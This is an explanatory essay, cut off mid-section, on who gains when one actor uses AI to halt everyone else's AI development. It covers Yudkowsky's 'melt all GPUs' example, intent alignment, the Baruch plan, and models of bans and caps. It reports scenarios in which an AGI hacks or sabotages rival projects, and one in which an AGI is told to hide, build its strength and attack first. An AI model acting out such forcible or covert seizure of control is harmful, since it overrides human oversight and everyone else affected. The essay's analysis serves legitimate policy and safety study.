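# Who gains when one actor halts AI development: the distributive effects of a pivotal act

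## What a pivotal act is, and the argument that it favours those already ahead

In writing about AI safety, a pivotal act is an action that makes a large positive difference to the very long-run future, usually with the help of powerful AI. The best-known kind is a halt, in which one company or government builds an AI that does what it wants and uses it to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. Most of the debate is about whether this could work and whether anybody has the right to try it, and much less is about who would gain. An actor that halted AI development would be in an unusual position afterwards, and perhaps everyone else who was ahead at the time would be too.

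### The term and its uses

Eliezer Yudkowsky defined the term in 2015 in *Pivotal act*, an entry on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. To qualify as pivotal, an act has to make a large difference a billion years later. Curing cancer or making a billion dollars on the stock market would not qualify, because the world would still have the same AI problem the next day. Raising human intelligence well beyond that of the smartest people now alive would qualify. So would preventing anyone from creating a hostile superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, though ideally the prevention would be temporary.

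Yudkowsky called "pivotal act" a "guarded term" because he expected readers to be tempted to stretch its meaning, and he asked them not to. If a funder offered grants for AI safety, for example, a researcher could write a paper on self-driving trucks and unemployment, then argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries hostile to each other, and that hostile countries are more likely to start an AI arms race. Each link is defensible, but the paper would be only one of a great many things that make the world go slightly better, and it would leave the AI problem unchanged. By contrast, an AI could scan the brains of fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed. They might still fail, but they would have decades or centuries to work carefully on a problem that everyone else has to rush.

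He also compared the situation to dealing from a deck of cards until an ace turns up, where a red ace is a good superintelligence and a black ace is a bad one. A card that raises the share of red aces from 10% to 90% is pivotal, while one that raises the odds of a red ace from 50% to 51% is very welcome but not pivotal. He added that a joker that permanently prevents any ace from turning up is hugely significant but not necessarily good. A halt that nobody ever lifts is such a joker, so stopping AI counts as a pivotal act only if something good comes of the extra time.

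In 2015 the word "pivotal" also covered disasters, such as an AI wiping out humanity. This made it awkward to ask how hard the easiest pivotal act would be, since destroying the world is presumably much easier than saving it. In November 2021 a colleague revised the entry with Yudkowsky's agreement. The revision restricted "pivotal" to good events that secure a win or drastically raise the chance of one, and put disasters under "existential catastrophe".

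By then the term was spreading, mostly through conversations that MIRI published in late 2021. The forum writer Raemon, in *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* (2022), suspected that most people had picked it up from context and never read the entry. They were using it for anything that delays AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do roughly whatever a human mind can) by a few years or decades. One reply was that a delay can qualify if it comes with a second step. If a plan would save the world provided humanity survives six years past the first AGI, then six years is enough. Without such a plan, the delay has to last as long as necessary. Another reader wanted to drop the term because it pushes people towards single heroic acts, whereas engineers make a nuclear power plant safe with many layers of modest precautions.

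Some people take "pivotal act" to mean world conquest, a reading Johannes Mayer complained about in *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are* (2023). The confusion is understandable, since a wiki entry titled *Pivotal act* offers only a guess at the meaning and leaves open whether it is taking over the world or preventing others from doing so.

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), the researcher Andrew Critch criticised the idea of a pivotal act, by which he meant a team with a safe AGI forcibly shutting down every other AGI project. The team might hack into competitors' computers and destroy their data, send tiny robots to find and wreck their hardware, or demonstrate a weapon and make threats. In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he contrasted a single act by one institution with a good outcome that many actors reach together, which he considers safer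 and more practical.

A minimal halt, the smallest version of what Critch describes, stops further AI development and aims to change nothing else. The executor is whoever carries it out, whether a company, a state or a group.

### Melting all the GPUs

The stock example of a pivotal act comes from a September 2021 conversation between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Yudkowsky supposed that, if a lot of other things go well, there will be a period of three months to two years in which only a very few actors have AGI. After that, too many will have it, and one of them will increase its power until it destroys the world. He argued that somebody therefore has to use an early AGI during that period to prevent this. His example was to build self-replicating, molecule-scale machines and release them into the open air, where they would melt all GPUs, the chips on which developers train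 and run AI, and do nothing else.

Yudkowsky used melting all GPUs as a stand-in for an easier act, which he did not name but thought was just as far outside what politicians will discuss. He was not proposing to melt the GPUs, because the machines would have to find every GPU on Earth while leaving everything else alone, and getting an AI to manage that safely is needlessly difficult. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect catastrophe, he called the example a mild overestimate of the power required. He said it had to be an overestimate, because otherwise melting the GPUs would be the least powerful act that works and he could no longer deny wanting to do it.

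We can test a proposed safe, limited AI by asking whether anyone could use it to shut down all the GPUs in the world. If not, it is probably too weak to stop the next project. Yudkowsky claims that no weak act will do, because anything strong enough to keep anyone else from building an AGI is strong enough to be dangerous.

The "smallest" pivotal act is the one that needs the least dangerous machine thinking. On Arbital, the central question about limited AI is which pivotal act would let people build a system that does only that one thing and is much safer because it doesn't do others. An act that is small in this sense could still have very large effects on who ends up with what, and nobody chose the GPU example with those effects in mind.

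A reader of Mayer suggested "melt all GPUs in the world and then shut down" as the standard case of a pivotal act, but another reader replied that this does not count. People would make more GPUs, so the system has to keep melting them until the world reaches some better situation. It also has to survive the reaction of everyone who was using the GPUs, so governments must either accept what it is doing or be unable to stop it. And somebody must be able to switch it off once people know how to build AI safely, or humanity loses most of what AI could have given it.

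Software is a problem as well as hardware. Researchers keep finding better algorithms, so a stock of old chips that is harmless today may be enough for AGI in ten years. In *AGI Ruin* Yudkowsky argued that even if all the powerful actors held back, they would only delay the deadline, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely worldwide. He estimated that about two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, followed by weaker actors with ever smaller shares of the world's computing power.

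On this account, the danger is that those behind will catch up. A halt of this kind works, if it works, by preventing them from ever getting to where the leader already is.

### An AI that does what its operators want

The executor needs an AI that will carry out the halt without turning against everyone. This property is usually called intent alignment. Paul Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) defines an AI as aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. An aligned AI can still make mistakes. If it buys apples because it wrongly believes its operator prefers them to oranges, it is misinformed but still aligned. In an interview, Filan and Christiano (2021) discuss the same idea and contrast it with an AI that wants paperclips while humanity wants to flourish.

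Christiano deliberately left the question of which thing is right out of his definition of intent alignment. This keeps the technical problem manageable, but it also means that an intent-aligned AI is aligned with somebody in particular. Seth Herd, in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), expects that people who solve alignment will probably use the solution to build AGI that follows human orders. Critch describes, and rejects, an argument for a halt that also involves an AI aligned with particular people. In that argument, the first group to build AGI aligns it with the group's own values, well enough to believe that it can safely give the AI instructions. The group first tells the AI to stop the other projects, but the definition of intent alignment doesn't rule out further instructions.

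### The distributive argument

No single author seems to have made the full case that such a halt favours those already ahead. The version below is reconstructed from remarks that several people have made for other purposes.

1. A lasting halt needs a lasting enforcer.
2. The executor keeps the system that does the enforcing.
3. Rivals lose their own most capable AI, or any chance of building it.
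4. Technological change stops, at least in AI and in whatever depends on AI, and technological change is one of the main ways in which lagging parties rise.
5. So the halt favours the executor first and other incumbents second.

An incumbent is any party already ahead when the halt begins, whether or not it helped cause the halt. It could be an AI company, a rich country or a rich family. A freeze is the situation the halt produces, in which AI capabilities stop advancing for everyone or for everyone except the executor.

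The need for an enforcer (1) follows from what happens to melted GPUs, and Mayer defends a more general version of this claim. He argues that preventing anyone from ever building a misaligned AGI requires constraining the whole world, which takes a great deal of control. He does not think one party must hold that control. A global regulator could hold it. He also imagines an article so clear that everyone who reads it becomes practically unable to build a misaligned AI by accident, in which case the control would be spread across its readers.

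The claim that the executor keeps its system (2) is mostly an assumption. If the halt has to continue, the system enforcing it has to keep running, and it presumably stays with whoever built it. A commenter on Barten's *AI regulation may be more important than AI alignment* (2023) raised a related worry about regulation, that the plan would sacrifice most of the future's value unless the people in charge of enforcement acted purely altruistically. The loss to rivals (3) follows directly from forcibly shutting down all other projects.

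The step about technological change (4) most needs filling in. Yudkowsky supplies half of it when he describes ever weaker actors gaining a capability that only the leader used to have, a process he sees as the threat. The distributive argument counts the same process as an opportunity for actors who are behind, which the halt removes along with the danger.

The two halves of the conclusion rest on different premises. The case for the executor's advantage depends on the enforcer, the executor's continued control of it and the rivals' loss (1 to 3), while the case for the incumbents' advantage depends on the claim about technological change (4) and on the halt lasting. If the executor dismantled its AI as soon as a neutral body took over enforcement, it would lose its special advantage, but the richest country in the world would still have one less way of being overtaken. If technological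 change turned out to help leaders more than laggards, a freeze would not favour incumbents, but an executor with the only advanced AI would still have a large advantage.

The executor need not be an incumbent in any wider sense, either. A small state with the right laboratory could carry out the halt and overtake countries many times its size. An incumbent that is not the executor can also lose a good deal. The second-best AI company, for example, is ahead of nearly everyone before the halt, but the halt directly targets it.

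"Favours" here refers to a party's position relative to others. A party can gain on its neighbours while everyone grows poorer, or fall behind them and still benefit because nobody destroyed the world. Whether people are better or worse off than if developers had raced to be first is a separate question.

The question of who gains from a pivotal act is easily confused with whether the act is a seizure of power, or whether the executor has any right to do it. Mayer concedes that preventing misaligned AGI means taking over the world to some extent. Critch agrees that humanity should develop ways to destroy AI hardware in an emergency. His main objection is to AGI developers planning to do it themselves, because the plan frightens their competitors and makes them race harder. He would rather they showed their evidence to influential outsiders and helped those outsiders regulate.

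One could settle all of that and still not know who gains. Suppose every government signs a treaty, an international agency enforces the halt, and nobody seizes power. The halt would be about as legitimate as a halt can be, yet the countries that were rich when they signed may stay ahead for longer than they otherwise would have. Or suppose a company acts alone, breaks every relevant law, and then spends twenty years using its AI mainly to benefit the world's poorest people. The company would have seized power with little or no legitimacy, but the people who gained most would be people who had never been ahead.

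## Whether the actor keeps its AI while rivals lose theirs

How unequal the world becomes after a halt depends mostly on what the executor does with its own AI once the other projects have stopped. The executor could destroy the AI, keep it running for a single task, keep it for any purpose, or give it to somebody else. Any working AI it still has is its retained system. The choices that leave the executor with the least are also the hardest to carry through.

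### An AI that acts once

Suppose the executor uses its AI to disable every rival project and then destroys that AI. Nobody has advanced AI afterwards, and the executor has given up more than anyone, because its AI was the only one capable of disabling the others.

A halt like this starts to wear off immediately because people can make new GPUs, and halts that don't involve melting GPUs have the same problem. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Herd supposes that AI improves fairly slowly, so the first AGI has to use ordinary methods. It would hack into rival projects' computers to sabotage their work, then watch the world closely for new projects. This surveillance has no obvious end, even though the sabotage could be over quickly.

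A commenter told Herd that an AI could attack first and win but be unable to stop people from building a new AI that displaces it. If it could stop them, the attack would be a pivotal act. Herd agreed but added that a successful act might still be very difficult. An actor that destroys its AI gives up the ability to stop others from building a new one.

Destroying its own AI wouldn't put the executor level with its rivals, either, because its engineers would still know how they had built an aligned AGI and nobody else would. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (March 1946), written by advisers to the US government, made a similar distinction about the atomic bomb. It attributed the American monopoly to both knowledge and physical facilities, and argued that sharing some theory with other countries would not give them the experience of making bombs. The executor would give up its facilities but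 keep its experience, so it would have a head start when everyone began rebuilding and would probably lead the same race again a few years later.

A single act could have lasting effects if governments used the delay to set up their own inspections. Governments would then enforce the halt after the AI was gone. The first premise of the distributive argument, that a lasting halt needs a lasting enforcer, still holds, but the enforcer doesn't have to be an AI or belong to the executor.

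### An enforcer with one job

The executor could instead leave behind a system that finds and disables forbidden AI projects and does nothing else. The executor would have a permanent veto over other people's AI, but nothing that cures diseases, designs products or wins wars. Its rivals would lose their AI projects but keep their armies, factories and universities. If the system applied the same rules to the executor's data centres, the executor couldn't build more capable AI either. This is about as close as anyone could get to a minimal halt, and it gives the executor much less than is assumed in the distributive argument.

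Keeping the system's job narrow is difficult. If the enforcer destroys everything that meets some fixed definition of a GPU, people will design chips that don't meet it and find ways to train AI on fewer chips. Somebody therefore has to keep updating the definition, and whoever can do that can presumably add things unrelated to AI.

Yudkowsky conceded something like this in the comments under his conversation with Ngo. He wrote that if an AI could make tiny machines that safely search the whole Earth for GPUs and melt them, it would probably not be much harder to have the machines melt other things, or to credibly threaten to.

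Yudkowsky was answering a reader who asked whether a major government would back the team that did the melting. If not, the reader expected the nearest authority to arrest the team, confiscate the AGI and put it to other uses. Yudkowsky said he couldn't see how anyone would realistically get into this position, even if they had solved alignment. He doubted that the owners of the big AI companies, or their local governments, would knowingly go along with a pivotal act. The least implausible route he could think of was for Demis Hassabis, co-founder of DeepMind, to form a secret team or make an emergency pact with the government of Singapore.

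The reader doubted that Singapore would be enough. It would have just destroyed a lot of other people's valuable property, so it would be under enormous legal and diplomatic pressure. Several larger governments would also be tempted to seize the AGI and the team. The reply was that Singapore would be much less attractive to threaten if its ally could find and melt arbitrary objects.

Both sides of this exchange seem right. The retained system gives larger states a reason to attack and can also deter them, but only if it can do more than enforce the halt. A system that can only melt GPUs can't stop an invading army. A weak executor therefore has a strong motive to expand what the system can do, and may have to do so within the first week of the halt. A superpower could rely on its existing army and keep the system narrow. The executors that were already ahead could therefore make do with a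 narrow system most easily.

### A general system under one owner

If the executor keeps an AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work while everyone else has to stop developing AI, the executor gains as large an advantage as the distributive argument claims. It has the enforcer, an unlimited supply of researchers and possibly the world's best military planner.

Friederich (2023) argues in *Symbiosis, not alignment, as the goal for liberal democracies* that people with a monopoly or near-monopoly on aligned AGI may have far more power than any current technology provides, including nuclear weapons. AGI is a more versatile weapon than a nuclear bomb because its owner can aim it more precisely, and it might manipulate or get around the people who control nuclear weapons. A dictator could use it for surveillance at home and military superiority abroad, and perhaps to live much longer, which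 would delay the problem of succession.

Friederich accepts that the first owners of aligned AGI might use it well, for example to reduce poverty and prevent pandemics. But he expects it to be misused eventually, because power changes people and because others will take over from them. Aligned AGI therefore stays dangerous for as long as it exists, whereas misaligned AGI is mainly dangerous until people learn how to align it. If he is right, an actor that halts its rivals' AI development but keeps its own AGI replaces a danger that might be temporary with one that lasts as long as the halt.

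Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, take up Friederich's claim and call the result "an unparalleled form of power concentration". The people in control could seize power secretly or manipulate whole populations into accepting them as leaders. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that any human deserves to be trusted with this power.

They reach this conclusion partly by assumption, though. They define AGI as better than people at virtually every intellectual task, and then assume that it is powerful enough to dominate humanity. Given those assumptions, its owner would almost certainly be powerful. But a halt may not need such a capable AI. An AI that can design chip-destroying machines, but cannot run a company, plan a war or write persuasive speeches, gives its owner much narrower power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung leave some room for this objection, since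 they think it is possible in principle to align AI without making misuse more likely, although they suspect that many current techniques do make it more likely.

The strength of this reply depends on why the AI is limited to enforcement. If it can't do anything else, the executor has only a veto. But if it can, and the executor has merely told it to stick to enforcement, the executor can change those instructions at any time, and an intent-aligned AI would follow the new ones. An AI capable of inventing a way to police every computer on Earth probably also has some general research ability.

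The size of the gap also depends on what the rivals lose. If the executor melts every GPU, the rivals lose modern AI altogether. If it only prevents anyone from training a more capable AI, they keep their existing systems, and the gap is the difference in capability between their best system and the executor's. Where the leading projects are only months apart, the gap could be quite small at first.

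### How a gap compounds

A small gap between the executor and its rivals may widen. The executor can pull ahead without threatening anyone if its economy grows faster than theirs for long enough.

Suppose the executor and the rest of the world start with economies of equal size. Suppose also, for illustration, that the executor's economy grows by 10% a year with the help of the AI system it kept, while the rest of the world's grows by 3%. After *t* years, the executor's economy is (1.10 / 1.03)^*t*, or roughly 1.068^*t*, times as large as the rest of the world's.

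| Years after the halt | Executor | Everyone else | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 to 1 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.16 | 1.4 to 1 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.34 | 1.9 to 1 |
| 20 | 6.73 | 1.81 | 3.7 to 1 |
| 40 | 45.26 | 3.26 | 13.9 to 1 |

The ratio of the executor's economy to its neighbour's doubles about every ten and a half years. An executor that starts with an economy a tenth the size of its neighbour's would overtake it after about 35 years, so even a small country could eventually have the largest economy if nobody took its AI away first.

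Everyone else still does reasonably well in this example, becoming 81% richer over 20 years. If they looked only at their own incomes, they might not notice anything wrong. But they have fallen behind the actor, which would have nearly four times their resources if the two sides ever disagreed about something important.

The outcome also depends heavily on when the advantage ends. If the executor gives up its AI after five years and then grows at 3% like everyone else, the ratio stays at about 1.4 to 1 indefinitely.

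The example assumes that the AI can keep the executor growing at 10% for decades. This is most plausible if the freeze exempts the executor, which can then keep improving its system. If the executor has to freeze its own AI too, it would presumably grow quickly while it put the AI to work throughout its economy and then slow down. The gap would widen and then level off, perhaps well short of 3.7 to 1. A freeze that binds the executor would therefore greatly benefit everyone else, but somebody would have to check that the executor complied.

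### Herd's moratorium

Herd describes what a well-meaning executor might do with a general system, but he expects people who run AGI projects to like power and governments to take world-changing power if they can get it. In the first version of his 2024 post, he thought the first people with AGI would probably not attempt a pivotal act, because it would be risky and they might lack the nerve. In that case, AGIs that can improve themselves would spread to more and more owners, until one owner told an AGI to hide, build up its strength and attack before anyone else did.

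He changed his mind after two days of discussion. He now thought the danger so obvious that the first group to control an AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act, even at considerable risk. He hopes the people in charge will talk to a superhuman AGI, think about world politics and pull themselves together. They would declare a global moratorium on developing and spreading AGI, and promise to share the benefits of their own AGI widely so that other governments would agree, "at least on paper". They would use the AGI to enforce the moratorium with as little force as possible. They would then use it to work out how to build an AI that acts on good values without taking orders from anyone, and put that AI in charge before somebody worse got hold of the first one.

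Until the last step, this is almost exactly the asymmetric case. The executor controls the enforcer, the research capacity and whatever the AGI produces, and everyone else has only a promise. Herd intends the arrangement to be temporary, and if the last step works, the executor ends up with no more control than anyone else. But the executor decides when the new AI is ready and has the most say in what counts as good values.

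The outcome also depends heavily on who acts first. Herd told a commenter that the worst human actor, rather than the best, might perform the pivotal act, since decent people are slower to risk mass destruction. He put some hope in a variation where a few AGI owners with similar values act together. Several parties would then keep their AI and could watch each other, although everyone outside the group would be just as far behind.

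### Giving the system to somebody else

An executor could avoid most of these problems by handing its system to a neutral body once the halt was in place. Nobody has done this with AI, but the United States proposed something similar for the atomic bomb in 1946, when it was the only country that had one. Many of the people involved sincerely wanted to give up that advantage, which makes it hard to argue that an executor would obviously keep its own.

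The Acheson-Lilienthal committee proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant that could make material for bombs. The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among many countries, so that no country would be far ahead if the arrangement collapsed and governments seized whatever was on their soil.

The transition would take years, and the order of the steps mattered. The committee thought the Authority had to take control of raw materials first, wherever they were. The American bombs, the factories at Oak Ridge and Hanford and the laboratory at Los Alamos would follow on a schedule for governments to negotiate. The committee acknowledged that if the plan broke down during the transition, the facilities would still be on American soil and the United States would be "in a favorable position". This was deliberate,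 as one of the committee's requirements in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* was that a failed plan should leave a nation such as the United States relatively secure compared with any other.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen as his delegate, put a tougher version to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), other countries had to accept controls before the United States gave up anything much:

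1. Countries would agree on a system of control, including a promise to renounce the bomb and punishments for breaking it.
2. The system would come into effective operation, with no country able to veto the punishments.
3. The United States would then stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had and give the Authority full information on how to produce atomic energy.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that Baruch also wanted a survey of Soviet resources at the start, so the Soviet Union would have revealed secrets while the United States revealed nothing comparable. They call this a "hidden U.S. veto" because the Americans could have walked away after the early stages having lost very little.

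Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a plan that put disarmament first. Every country would promise never to make or use atomic weapons and would destroy its stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect, though only the United States had any at the time. Each country would have six months from the same date to pass laws against violations, and the Soviet Union would keep its veto in the Security Council.

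Gromyko was still defending this order two years later, at the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948). He argued that international control had no purpose until countries had banned what they meant to control. He said the objection that a country might secretly break the ban could be made against any treaty. He described Baruch's Authority as an international trust that American financial and industrial monopolies would run.

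Baruch's sequence left the Soviet Union exposed, because it would open its territory to inspectors while the United States kept its bombs and could still abandon the plan. The United States would be exposed under Gromyko's, since it would disarm relying on a promise. The Americans feared that without robust verification the Soviet Union or some other country would keep building weapons in secret (Summerscales, 2026, *The Race to Nonproliferation*).

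The historian David Holloway notes in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* that Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. The foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, publicly condemned Baruch's plan as a way to keep the American monopoly, and in November 1946 Stalin approved a Soviet proposal for permanent international inspection within the Security Council system. But the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up building his own bomb. In December 1946 ten members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for the American proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in August 1949.

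The failure is weak evidence about how a monopolist's terms affect an agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe think that it had more causes than were needed to produce it, and that by the middle of 1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. The terms are more informative, because they show that even people who meant to surrender a monopoly arranged to surrender it last.

The executor of an AI halt would have a better excuse than the Americans did for giving up its technology last. Its AI enforces the halt, so if the executor handed it over before the new body was ready, the rival projects would start again. But the rivals have to stop on the first day, while the executor decides when to hand over its AI. If it waits five years, the executor in the earlier example is 40% ahead at the handover.

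The new body would also have a great deal of power. Baruch said that the Authority had to lead the world in atomic knowledge to recognise misuse, and he wanted it to have the sole right to research atomic explosives. A body that enforced an AI halt would probably also have to continue research while everyone else stopped, so that it understood new ways of building AI before anyone else tried them. Handing over the system therefore moves the advantage to whoever controls the body, and Gromyko complained that the Americans would control the Authority. A historian at Los Alamos told Summerscales that the Soviets already thought the United States had an unfair advantage in the Security Council.

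### Where the comparison with the bomb breaks down

The United States had a nuclear monopoly in 1946 but hadn't stopped other countries from developing the bomb, so the Soviet Union could reject Baruch's terms and build its own, which it did. The Acheson-Lilienthal committee expected the situation to change profoundly within five to twenty years whatever the United States did, which was a good reason to trade the monopoly for something while it was still worth having. An actor that successfully halts its rivals' AI development has no such deadline. Its rivals can't reject its terms and catch up on their own, because the halt prevents it, so the actor has much less reason to bargain with them.

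The bomb was also less useful to monopolise than a general AI would be. James Byrnes, the US Secretary of State, at first took a hard line with the Soviets and came to support sharing control only after he found that the bomb wasn't helping him in negotiations. This is weak evidence against the claim that a monopoly on the most powerful technology always brings unmatched power. But a bomb is useful only for destruction or threats, whereas a general AI could do research, run factories and advise the negotiators.

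Zaidi and Dafoe add that once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack, more nuclear weapons bring it little strategic benefit. This eventually allowed the Soviet Union to reach rough parity. They see no obvious point at which more advanced AI would stop bringing further benefit. If there is no such point, an executor that keeps its system for another ten years would see its advantage grow throughout that time.

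They also think that nuclear activity is easier to verify than AI activity, and a handover of AI would be particularly hard to check. A country that gives a bomb to an international authority has one fewer, but an AI is largely a set of computer files, so the executor could give the new body a perfect copy and keep the original. Inspectors would have to search the executor's computers to be sure it hadn't, and until the handover was complete, only the executor's own AI would be capable of forcing it to let them in.

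## What a freeze holds in place: levels, gaps or the chance to catch up

The distributive argument assumes that technological change would have led someone to overtake the incumbents, so a halt freezes the balance of power in the incumbents' favour. But "freezing the balance of power" can mean several things, and some halts do none of them.

Suppose three parties, A, B and C, have AI with a capability of 100, 70 and 10 on some common scale. A's capability grows by 20% a year, B's by 40% and C's by 60%. The numbers are invented, but they separate three things that a freeze might hold in place:

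- The level of each party's capability, which is 100, 70 or 10.
- The ratio between the parties. B has 70% of A's capability and C has 10%.
- The direction in which the ratio is moving. B gains on A by about 17% a year, because 1.40 / 1.20 is about 1.17, and C gains on A by about 33%.

After *t* years, B's capability divided by A's is 0.7 × (1.40 / 1.20)^*t*. This reaches 1 after about 2.3 years, when B passes A. C passes A after about 8 years and passes B after about 14.6 years.

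If everyone stops, the levels and the ratio stay where they are, and B no longer gains on A. If everyone instead grows at 20% a year, the levels rise but the ratio stays at 100 to 70 to 10, so B still doesn't gain on A. The absolute gap between them even widens, from 30 points to 60 in just under four years. Preserving the balance of power means keeping this ratio fixed, so a promise to do so always prevents a rising party from catching up.

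Claims that one party is some number of months behind another have a similar problem. B is about two years behind, since A was at 70 about two years ago. If everyone stops, B will still be at 70 in twenty years, and the two-year delay will have become permanent. Kyle Chan told a US House committee in April 2026 that China's top AI models lag behind the best American ones by several months or more. That lag is a modest disadvantage while both countries keep advancing, but it would become a lasting one if both had to stop.

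### Bans, caps and destruction

A ban on all new development leaves everyone with the AI they already have. A cap lets those below it keep advancing until they reach it. Destruction removes existing AI, either from everyone or from everyone but the executor. The table shows each party's capability after five years, assuming that its growth rate stays constant until it reaches a limit.

| Kind of halt | A | B | C |
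|---|---|---|---|
| None | 249 | 376 | 105 |
| Ban on all new development | 100 | 70 | 10 |
| Cap at 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Cap at 50, existing AI exempt | 100 | 70 | 50 |
| Only A's hardware survives | 100 to 249 | 0 | 0 |
| Nobody's hardware survives | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ban fits the distributive argument. A stays first for as long as the ban lasts, when it would otherwise have fallen to second place during the third year. The ban stops B from taking the lead but also protects it from C. Since B is ahead of C but behind A, it may have trouble deciding whether to support a ban.

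A cap at 100 has the opposite effect. B catches up with A after about 1.1 years, and C does so after about 4.9. C gains a lot, because after five years it has almost the capability it would have had anyway (100 instead of 105), while the others are held at 100. B catches up sooner than it would have without a halt, but never gets ahead.

A higher cap mostly postpones this. If the cap is 200, B reaches it after about 3.1 years, A after 3.8 and C after 6.4. A lower cap can act much like a ban. If the cap is 50 and nobody has to give up capability they already have, C reaches 50 in about 3.4 years and then stays at half of A's capability.

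One of the most detailed proposals for an international halt resembles the low cap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from MIRI, would prohibit training an AI with more than 10^24 computing operations but let people keep using existing AI. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times that many operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times. *The Closing Window* (2026) discusses a similar regime and explains that existing systems are exempt because they are not catastrophically dangerous. If developers had built a dangerous one before the halt, inspectors would also have to monitor its use.

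The exemption is less unfair to latecomers than the example suggests, because anyone can download these two models. C could use a model at 70 without being able to build one. The exemption helps companies more when nobody else can download their best models.

Scher and colleagues nevertheless list giving up the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their agreement, which suggests that not every halt favours incumbents. They presumably mean that the United States could no longer extend its lead, while other countries could still train AI up to the limit.

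*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out that AI would keep improving under a limit on computing operations because developers would find better data and algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, after three years a developer training at the limit could achieve what took 27 times as many operations at the start. The draft therefore also restricts research on algorithms.

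If a freeze caps only training, the leader might gain most. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study chips that could check or enforce rules about their own use. They note that under a training cap, a country with more chips could still run more AI research assistants. Those assistants would find better algorithms, which would in turn make better assistants. Capping capability directly would deal with this, but it requires tests that developers can't cheat.

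Even a perfect cap on capability does not limit how many copies of a model a country can run. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. A country with three-quarters of the world's chips could run three times as many copies of the same model as all other countries combined.

Some people want a cap because it lets others catch up. In Plan A, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the United States and China agree to pause once AI matches top human experts. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, says in an interview that other companies and countries should be able to reach the frontier, and that several would do so during the pause (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). AI would become a commodity, with many equivalent products competing for customers. The plan also requires developers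 to publish their research, which gives followers more to copy.

How fast they catch up depends on how much of their progress was copying in the first place. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader. Copying closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it contributes less and less as the follower approaches. Let *G* be the gap when the leader stops, *a* the speed of the follower's own research, and *d* the share of the gap that copying closes each month. If *a* stays constant, the follower catches up after

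*T* = ln(1 + *dG*/*a*) / *d* months.

In Gan's main scenario, the follower starts six months behind and gets about 81% of its initial progress from copying, and its own research can also speed up. It needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped.

Under the same formula, B also takes longer to reach the cap. If four-fifths of B's initial progress came from copying A, and its own research continued at a constant speed, B would need about 2.6 years to reach a cap at 100, rather than 1.1. Kokotajlo thinks China is in a similar position, with progress that largely piggybacks on America's. A cap would still let followers catch up, but later than their past growth suggests.

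Destroying all advanced hardware except the executor's leaves only the executor with AI. If A is the executor, B falls from 70 to zero and C from 10 to zero, so the second-placed party loses seven times as much as the last.

Destroying everyone's hardware would do the most harm to whoever relied on it most, and very little to a country that had hardly adopted AI. The biggest loser would probably be A, and in the real world probably the United States. The Carnegie Endowment puts the biggest American technology companies' spending on computing clusters at around $670 billion in 2026, about 2% of the country's GDP.

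But once the AI is gone, power depends on armies, money and territory, and A, B and C may rank differently on those than they did on AI. C could move from last place to first if it has the largest army. If A has the largest army, it could still come first even after losing more than anyone else.

The ranking would then last until somebody rebuilt the infrastructure. Scher and colleagues suggest this might take a country a decade or more if governments decommissioned existing chips and the supply chain that makes them.

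### Who was gaining

Whether a halt favours incumbents therefore depends on where the limit binds, who is exempt and who was gaining before the halt.

Suppose A had been growing at 60% a year and C at 20%. Without a halt, A's lead over C would grow from 10 to 1 to about 42 to 1 in five years. A ban would hold it at 10 to 1, so the same ban, with the same starting levels as before, now favours C.

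Aarne and Petrie worry that a lead in AI helps the leader extend it, and that those behind may find it practically impossible to catch up while growth continues. Gan assumes that followers learn from leaders and so stay close behind. It isn't clear which view is closer to the truth, and both could be right at different times. Followers can copy what leaders publish or sell, but a leader that kept its best AI for its own research might start to pull away.

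The date of the halt also affects who gains. With the original growth rates, a ban that began in three years would hold A at 173, B at 192 and C at 41, so it would favour B as the incumbent. A therefore has a reason to want the ban now and B to want it later, even if they agree completely about how dangerous AI is.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

Governments have frozen a military ratio before. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building larger fleets. In February 1922 they signed a treaty with France and Italy to limit capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers at the centre of every major navy. The treaty text in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) sets limits of 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy, a ratio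 of 5:5:3:1.67:1.67.

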